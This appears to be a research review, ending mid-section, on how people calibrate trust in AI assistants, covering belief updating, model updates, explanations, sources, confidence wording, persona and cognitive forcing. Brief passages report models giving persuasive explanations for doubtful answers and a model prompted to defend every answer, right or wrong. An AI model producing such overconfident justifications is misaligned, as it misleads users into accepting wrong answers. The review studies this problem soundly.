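*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people respond to each of an assistant's successes and failures. In the study, 240 people used one simulated assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

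Each participant did the tasks in random order, with ten questions per task. Participants made 7,200 decisions in total, each time either answering the question themselves or letting the assistant answer. After each decision, they saw the right answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Such immediate feedback is unusual, but Biswas and colleagues point out that some real tasks provide it, such as writing code that one can run.

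They compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The method treats a person's starting belief as if it came from an imaginary record of earlier answers:

new belief = (S × p + right answers) ÷ (S + all answers)

Here p is the starting belief and S is the number of answers in the imaginary record. Someone with p = 70% and S = 10 behaves as if they had already seen seven right answers out of ten. After one wrong answer, their belief should fall to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. The larger S is, the less each new answer changes the belief.

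The researchers estimated S by asking people, before each task, what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required, so the person in the example would drop to about 67% instead of 64%. Since the benchmark came from participants' own predictions, the result partly means that people changed their minds less than they had said they would.

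Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67% of the estimates behind that average did not change at all after feedback. The rest moved, on average, about 95% as far as the formula required. People were more likely to revise an estimate when the result was further from what they had expected.

The reanalysis shows that "half the normal rate" does not describe how a typical person responds to each answer. But it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to pay attention, because selecting only the estimates that moved makes the movements look larger. People may also change their minds without changing their estimates, because they round their answers or do not bother to move a slider by two points.

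Ten answers are also too few to correct a firm belief, even for someone who follows the formula exactly. A person who starts the grammar task at 70% with S = 10, then sees three right answers and seven wrong ones, should end at 50%, which is still 20 points above the assistant's real accuracy.

Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy did affect how much they relied on it. When their estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher, the odds that they would hand it the next question were nearly a fifth higher. For a given estimate, greater confidence in their own ability made them less likely to hand over a question.

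### Carrying trust from one task to another

A chatbot's accuracy may differ greatly between grammar, travel and picture tasks, even in the same window. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried some of their trust from one task to the next. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis.

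People who are generally optimistic about AI would give higher estimates on every task, which could produce such a link without any carry-over. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of willingness to trust automation started tasks about eight points higher. The analysis allowed for stable differences between people, but it had only two task changes per person.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's accuracy on one task predicted the starting estimate for the next. Personality cannot explain that link, because the task order was random.

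Some carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks is reasonable. A new user who sees an assistant fail at grammar has learned something about how carefully its makers built it, and could reasonably expect a little less of its travel plans. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they assume that a rational user would start each unrelated task afresh. Users can still carry over too much, but the experiment does not establish how much would be right. The researchers also chose the three accuracy levels themselves, so the real relationship between an assistant's skills may be stronger or weaker than the one participants faced.

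### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, a pattern often called the "jagged frontier". Errors on easy tasks might therefore reduce users' trust more than other errors do. For example, someone who sees an assistant miscount the letters in a word might doubt its tax advice.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five were wrong, and the errors were either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew a new diagram correctly.

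Participants did best by bidding what they thought using the tool was worth. The computer drew a price at random. If a participant had bid at least that much, they paid the drawn price and used the tool; otherwise they did neither. Someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time, and cared only about the average payoff, should bid 25 cents.

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Taken at face value, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had just watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. A 40-point drop in observed accuracy therefore lowered the implied expectation by only 12 points. However, the bids don't measure trust alone, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted their own skill or disliked risk.

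Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (the averages were 23 and 25 cents, p = .16). But they did cause a larger drop in people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate after it failed at easy tasks. An error on an easy task may therefore damage people's opinion of an assistant more than it changes their use of it.

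Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can learn it. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. Participants who noticed it could bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, but the main test would not detect this because it averaged the bids. The pattern is much harder to see in ordinary use. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but the researchers found this only when they explored the data afterwards.

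### When the assistant changes

Companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant, and what a user has learned about the old version may not apply to the new one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

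In 1,000 cases, the errors fall from 50 to 20. If the doctor had been checking the groups where the old system failed, she might have caught nearly all 50. The 20 new errors are among patients she no longer checks, so her own decisions could get worse even though the system has improved.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Instead of accepting Marvin's label, they could have the correct one worked out for them, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

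For some players, the update removed errors and added none, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than players who got no update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. They did worse than players who kept the older, less accurate version, and recovered only as they learned the new pattern.

The payments show why. A player who knew the old pattern perfectly accepted 80% of the labels, all of them right, and earned an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all the new errors fell outside that pattern, a player who followed the same rule would accept 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100, and earn an average of 0.2 cents. In this extreme case, the player would do better to accept every label from the new version, which would earn an average of 1 cent.

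Marvin was a simple classifier, and the players saw the result of every decision. Users of a conversational assistant often don't get this feedback, so they might take longer to notice that it has started making different errors. They may not even know that it has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" and warns that users may defer to a new version simply because they assume newer is better. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to other changes that affect a system's behavior, such as a redesigned interface or different human oversight.

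After an update, users may trust an assistant too much or too little. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it less accurate. Trust that is too low may last even longer. A user who stopped asking an assistant for help with spreadsheets after an old version made repeated mistakes will not see the new version get them right. Telling users that the model has changed would at least give them a reason to try again, and the paper also cites evidence that even a brief update notice can help repair trust after failures.

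## Which features of an answer make it look more reliable than it is?

Length and explanations make an answer look more reliable than it is. People accept more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers are longer or include explanations. Links to accurate sources slightly help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and wording that reflects the model's confidence may also help. The evidence on friendly or human-like assistants is mixed.

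### What people infer from a model's answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities match the model's accuracy reasonably well, but users normally see only the text of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with how confident people are in the model's answer after reading it.

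The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered four-option multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Participants read each question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. Most knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the answers from their own knowledge.

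The calibration gap is how much worse people's estimates match the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average estimate − share right|

When people estimated the chance that GPT-3.5's answers were right, their average error was about 29 percentage points, mostly because they overestimated the model. An error of 30 points would mean, for example, that only six of ten answers given a 90% chance of being right were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. For all three models, the model's own confidence had a much smaller error than people's estimates.

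The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure here is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, people's sensitivity to the difference (d′) was about a third of the models'.

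The choice of questions probably enlarged the calibration gap. The researchers included about equal numbers of questions on which the model was sure and unsure, and its accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Someone who expected a more typical mix would have overestimated the model's accuracy. The choice of questions less easily explains the discrimination gap, because the AUC depends on how people ranked the answers, not on how high their estimates were.

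### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in the nine-word responses. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, were 25 and over 100, and values above 10 count as strong evidence. But the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses. A user who accepts any answer that seems likely enough to be right would therefore accept more right answers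 and more wrong ones when the explanations are longer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models produce convincing explanations for answers in which they have low confidence. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after giving its answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. The researchers did not test either idea.

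### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The same experiments varied how sure the model sounded. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People's estimates rose as the wording became more confident.

The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In this subset, the calibration and discrimination gaps both narrowed for all three models.

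This is promising evidence, but no participant used an assistant that always worded its answers this way. People might learn to pay more attention to a reliable "I am not sure", or they might stop noticing it. The wording also can be no more informative than the model's confidence. With an AUC of about 0.75, if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model assigns higher confidence to the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

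Matched wording did not improve final accuracy. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions. They followed the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as GPT-3.5, at 51% to its 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

People were better at recognising doubtful answers when the wording expressed that doubt, but they rarely knew enough to replace them with better ones. Outside an experiment, a user who sees "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask someone else, so the warning may help more than these results suggest.

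### How people respond to "I'm not sure"

People are very sensitive to how a model expresses confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, using a simulated trivia task without real model output.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
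| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "quite sure" are 40 points apart. If a model used such phrases interchangeably, its choice of phrase would strongly affect which answers people accept without giving them any useful information.

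In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately.

The higher accuracy could mean that people became more reluctant to accept any answer, not that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A phrase that appears on every answer can only make people more cautious in general, while one that appears mainly on doubtful answers can also help them decide which to reject.

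### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. "Explanation" here means the details given to support an answer, which may not reflect how the model reached it.

In the first round, participants agreed with ChatGPT's initial answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then had them retry the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so follow-up prompts often made people more confident in an answer without changing it.

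Participants said they judged answers by their explanations, sources and internal consistency. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

The researchers tested these features in an experiment with 308 people and eight yes-or-no questions. A fictional assistant called Theta gave four right answers and four wrong ones, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches, and they never learned which answers were right. The table shows percentages, and the last column is a simple average because half the answers were right.

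| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| **With explanation** | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| **With sources** | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| **With both** | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

When answers came without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers. In a pilot study, fewer than half the people had answered each question correctly.

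Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as would happen if they lowered their standard for accepting any answer. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources again increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

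Explanations and sources also made people more confident when they were wrong. After a wrong answer from Theta, confidence averaged 4.9 out of 7 with the answer alone and 5.6 when it came with an explanation and sources. Explanations made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open the links, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

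These results are more encouraging than those of Yazan and colleagues, who found that visiting ordinary websites did not improve accuracy. Sources help only if they contradict the assistant when it is wrong. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, while Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that a web search could seem to confirm.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people spot wrong answers. One of Theta's responses, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

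Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the explanations for right answers did. Noticing a contradiction was therefore a very good reason to reject an answer in this experiment, but users get no such warning when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways.

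### Full text, passages or an explanation

In the study by Irons and colleagues, one group checked an AI's answers against a full science article, another against a language model's explanation, and a third against the three paragraphs of the article that best matched the wording of the AI's answer. Confidence is on a five-point scale, and time covers correct judgments only. The last two rows are estimates that assume exactly 30% of the AI's answers were wrong.

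| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgments that were correct** | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| **Seconds per judgment** | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| **Confidence** | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| **AI answers accepted** | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| **Right answers rejected** | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People worked fastest with explanations and second fastest with passages. Those with explanations missed far more errors than the others but felt just as sure of their judgments.

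The estimated rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation, so the groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differed mainly in their threshold for accepting an answer, which was lowest with explanations and highest with passages.

The best aid therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be more accurate than the full-article group whenever the AI was right more than about 82% of the time.

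The overall averages combine simple and complex answers, for which the results differed. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people with the full article, passages or explanations were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also appeared more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who could not find enough evidence in the passages tended to reject the answer, while people with explanations may have accepted it to avoid the effort of checking.

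Explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Trust averaged 5.4 out of 7 in the explanation group, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given passages. Yet the groups trusted the supporting material itself about equally.

The way the researchers produced the explanations probably made them more misleading. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes generated an objection to a wrong one. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. A model that checked for errors might have helped them more.

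The researchers also excluded cases in which people had mostly not opened the supporting material, so the comparison applies to people who look at such material. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not look at it.

### Human-like language and persona

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as intentions or emotions, to things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this tendency affects people's view of AI. The paper describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users credit a program with more understanding or empathy than its workings justify.

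Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. A chatbot can seem to understand what it is saying when it writes coherently, uses emotional language or refers to itself. The researchers argue that people may get this impression even when they know the chatbot is a computer program. Users might then judge its answers as they would a trusted expert's.

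The review groups 21 concerns into five categories, one of which covers risks to people's knowledge and judgment. It gives a plausible reason why a human-like manner could increase over-reliance but, as a literature survey, doesn't measure how many more wrong answers people accept as a result.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a friendly and a scientific persona in a health search. The 57 participants read a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health in which one of the assistant's three replies contained an error. The friendly version used emojis and humour, and warned that unfiltered coffee might "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific version used statistics and technical terms, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic". Both gave the same information and linked to accurate sources.

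Two-thirds of the participants opened no links. One said they were satisfied because the assistant had included sources, but admitted not checking them. The number of different links people opened did not differ significantly overall between the personas. Counting repeat visits, however, people loaded source pages more often with the friendly persona.

This result is weak. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each and together accounted for at least two-fifths of all page loads. The analysis also used 17 predictors for 57 people and estimated an effect of −71 on a logarithmic scale. That is an impossibly large difference between the personas, usually a sign that a model has too many variables for its data.

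The same problem affects the finding that the better persona depended on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific persona, while those with high health literacy opened more with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the scientific persona's technical language may have been hard for people with low health literacy to follow, which led them to look further. That is plausible, but the low-literacy group had only 17 people, divided between the two personas.

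Persona had no detectable effect on trust, on how often people agreed with the assistant or on how accurately they answered three true-or-false questions. With so few people and questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Yazan and colleagues found a different pattern. A warm chatbot made people more likely to accept wrong answers but did not change how much they checked. Their experiment was larger and compared a warm style with a neutral one, whereas Degachi and colleagues compared friendliness with scientific language, which can also make an answer seem credible. If both styles increase acceptance, comparing them may show no difference even though each would differ from a plain answer.

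Earlier studies of health communication also conflict. Degachi and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred health information from peers over experts, but also a later one in which social media posts in scientific language were more popular. In another study, younger people felt a stronger bond with expert-like chatbots and older people with peer-like ones. Emojis improved ratings of a chatbot for mental wellbeing but lowered ratings of one for physical health. These studies mostly measured how much people liked a style or were influenced by it, which doesn't show whether the style helped them spot errors.

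A human-like manner does not necessarily make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. Freire and colleagues count first-person language among the features that make a system seem human, but the first-person phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with an AI less often. Removing every "I" to make an assistant seem less human would also remove that warning.

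## Which ways of prompting doubt improve results?

Making wrong answers easier to detect improves results, but telling people once to be skeptical does not. Designs that make people think before they accept an answer reduce over-reliance, but in the best-known experiment people were no more accurate overall, probably because they also rejected more right answers. Small experiments suggest an assistant can help by arguing for its answer when the user's trust is low and against it when trust is high.

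A method that reduces over-reliance may only have raised people's threshold, so under-reliance and final accuracy matter too.

### Telling people to be skeptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction to stay skeptical. Their 131 participants first classified 216 pictures alone, then repeated the task on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted coloured geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others separated photographs from AI-generated images. The researchers ran four experiments, one in a laboratory and one online for each task.

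All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. Those given the skeptical instructions also read that some mistakes might be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They were advised to use the AI cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the task. Its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45% in the middle third, and returned to 90% in the last third. The table combines all four experiments, and its last row is calculated from the reported numbers of decisions.

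| | Neutral instructions | Skeptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice accepted** | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| **Right advice rejected** | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| **Final accuracy** | 79.4% | 79.2% |

The advice was right 79.7% of the time, so neither group did better than someone would have done by accepting all of it. The researchers' Bayes factors favoured no difference between the groups by about 12 to 1 for wrong advice and 25 to 1 for right advice. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis treats thousands of decisions as independent even though each person made many of them.

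A finer analysis compared how well people classified the pictures with and without advice. Correct advice helped the skeptical group slightly less than the neutral group, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. So the instruction, if it had any effect, made people benefit less from correct advice. In the shapes task, the skeptical group did better in the laboratory version but worse in the online version.

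Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. Trust fell and distrust rose once the advice had become much worse, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. (The paper's abstract says trust rose, and the printed coefficients seem consistent with that. But the results section, the discussion and a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, all describe a fall.) But performance recovered fully in the last third, so people apparently kept using the advice even though they trusted it less.

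These results are evidence against using the skeptical instructions, but they don't show whether greater skepticism would help, because people who read those instructions did not report detectably less trust than the others. The two sets of instructions were also fairly similar, since both mentioned possible errors and recommended using the AI.

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display. They cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. A permanent disclaimer may work better because people can see it when they decide, though it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

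### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as the checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" doctors use. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI.

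The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove, and was right 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements and explained them.

The two ordinary designs showed people the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion, depending on the design. The researchers found no significant differences among these three.

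The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove, in percent. The third row is an estimate that assumes exactly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong suggestions accepted** | – | 64 | 48 |
| **Right answers when the AI was wrong** | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| **Right answers when the AI was right** | 40 | 72 | 67 |
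| **Right answers overall** | 42 | 56 | 57 |

With the forcing designs, accuracy was 19 points higher when the AI was wrong but about five points lower when it was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. By this rough arithmetic, forcing people to think would improve accuracy with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time and reduce it with a more accurate one.

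The forcing designs seem to have made people slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as raising their threshold for accepting a suggestion. Under signal detection theory, if only the threshold had changed, acceptance of right suggestions would have fallen to about 57%, well below the estimated 67%. Any improvement was too small to raise overall accuracy by a detectable amount.

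The benefit was smaller when people also had to choose the best replacement. Over-reliance then fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, but they analysed the two halves of the sample separately, and a significant result in only one half does not establish that the halves differed. Over-reliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

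Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64), but not as more difficult. On average, they trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. People with a high need for cognition, who seemed to gain the most from the forcing designs, did trust and like them significantly less.

### Forcing questions for language models

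People who use language models often have to judge a whole draft instead of a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) adapted cognitive forcing to this kind of work in an experiment with 214 people. One task was to analyse a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and most participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

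Some of the questions were about the plan's assumptions, and others were "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two kinds appeared to be ineffective or even harmful. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users said the "what if" questions were more helpful.

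This result is encouraging because the study involved the kind of writing that people now do with AI. But its research questions covered over-reliance, mental load, users' opinions and how often people revised their judgments. They did not cover how often people rejected good drafts, so the questions put to participants may have made them stricter about all drafts without helping them recognise the bad ones.

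Forcing people to take steps to check an answer may also increase automation bias, according to work by Ashktorab and colleagues cited in *Who Does What?* (2026). They tried to help people catch language models' false statements with steps such as reading the source first or highlighting text. One possible explanation is that people who have completed a required step feel they have already checked the answer.

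In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried a gentler prompt, an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make the four people who tested it more aware of what they had borrowed. That could help writers who want to keep their own voice, but the editor doesn't show whether the borrowed text is right.

### Making answers easier to check

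In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people over-rely on AI when checking its answers seems like too much trouble. An explanation therefore gives them no new reason to check if checking it takes as long as solving the problem. The researchers think this is why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments.

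In a test of the account, participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the right one. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In Study 1, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. Small mazes were easy to solve without help. In large mazes, following the highlighted path was much easier than searching for the exit, and people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 80%.

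Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on over-reliance rather than on how often people rejected correct exits. In an unplanned analysis, they found that the highlighted path also raised accuracy in large mazes, so any increase in rejected correct exits was too small to cancel the benefit.

In Study 2, another 170 people got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". Written directions through a maze are laborious to follow, and people who had them accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

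Study 3 made the AI's errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people readily reject an answer once they can see what is wrong with it.

In Study 4, 114 participants earned one cent for each right answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when the reward was higher. The AI was wrong a fifth of the time, so checking an answer perfectly would earn them, on average, at most 0.2 cents extra with the low reward and ten cents with the high one. Basic pay was about 20 cents a minute, so at that rate the low reward would justify less than a second of checking per answer and the high one about half a minute.

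A reward can help only if people can find the error by trying harder. That may be why a bonus made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions task, where some errors took specialist knowledge to spot, while a reward with feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which people could solve by thinking.

Harder tasks do not always make people rely more on AI. In the maze experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer over-relied more on medium mazes than on small ones. But Welzel and Vincent cite a study in which people used less AI-generated text as writing tasks demanded more advanced thinking. The findings may not conflict, because people can use less of an AI's text without accepting fewer of its errors.

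The mazes are a favourable case for explanations because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and a path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning has failed. A chatbot's explanation usually offers no such proof, so people can find it easy to read and still miss an error, as many did in Irons and colleagues' experiment.

The links in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta were more like the highlighted path, because they gave people something outside the answer to compare it with. A quotation shown beside its source, or code that users can run on an example whose result they know, should do the same, although the maze experiments tested neither.

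### Responding to the user's trust

A permanent warning or compulsory pause affects people who trust an assistant too little as well as those who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that responds to how much the user currently trusts it.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the right answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help them. The researchers used that rating to decide what the assistant would do on the next problem.

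University graduates answered two-option science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from four options. Without help, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated the assistant in all but the last experiment, so they controlled its accuracy. One version stated its confidence accurately and was right 71% of the time. Another, used only for the science questions, was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

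When doctors' first diagnoses differed from the assistant's, their reliance on it varied with their trust. Before the assistant's behaviour was changed, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Across the three settings, trust correlated positively with how often people switched to the assistant's answer when they disagreed with it (.80 to .95) and with over-reliance (.50 to .78). It correlated negatively with under-reliance (−.74 to −.90).

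These correlations are much higher than others in the field because the researchers grouped all decisions by trust rating and calculated the correlations from the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between people and problems. Suppose people switch in 30% of disagreements when their trust is 0, and the share rises by three percentage points with each one-point increase in trust, to 60% at 10. Trust and the average switching rate would then have a perfect correlation of 1. But if every rating were equally common, the correlation between trust and a single decision would be only about .19. Trust can therefore predict how often a group will accept advice and still be a weak predictor of what one person will do next.

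In the main experiments, the assistant added an explanation written by GPT-4o, which gave reasons why its answer was right when trust was 4 or lower and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table shows the changes the researchers report in those cases, as ranges across the three settings. "Both errors combined" is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

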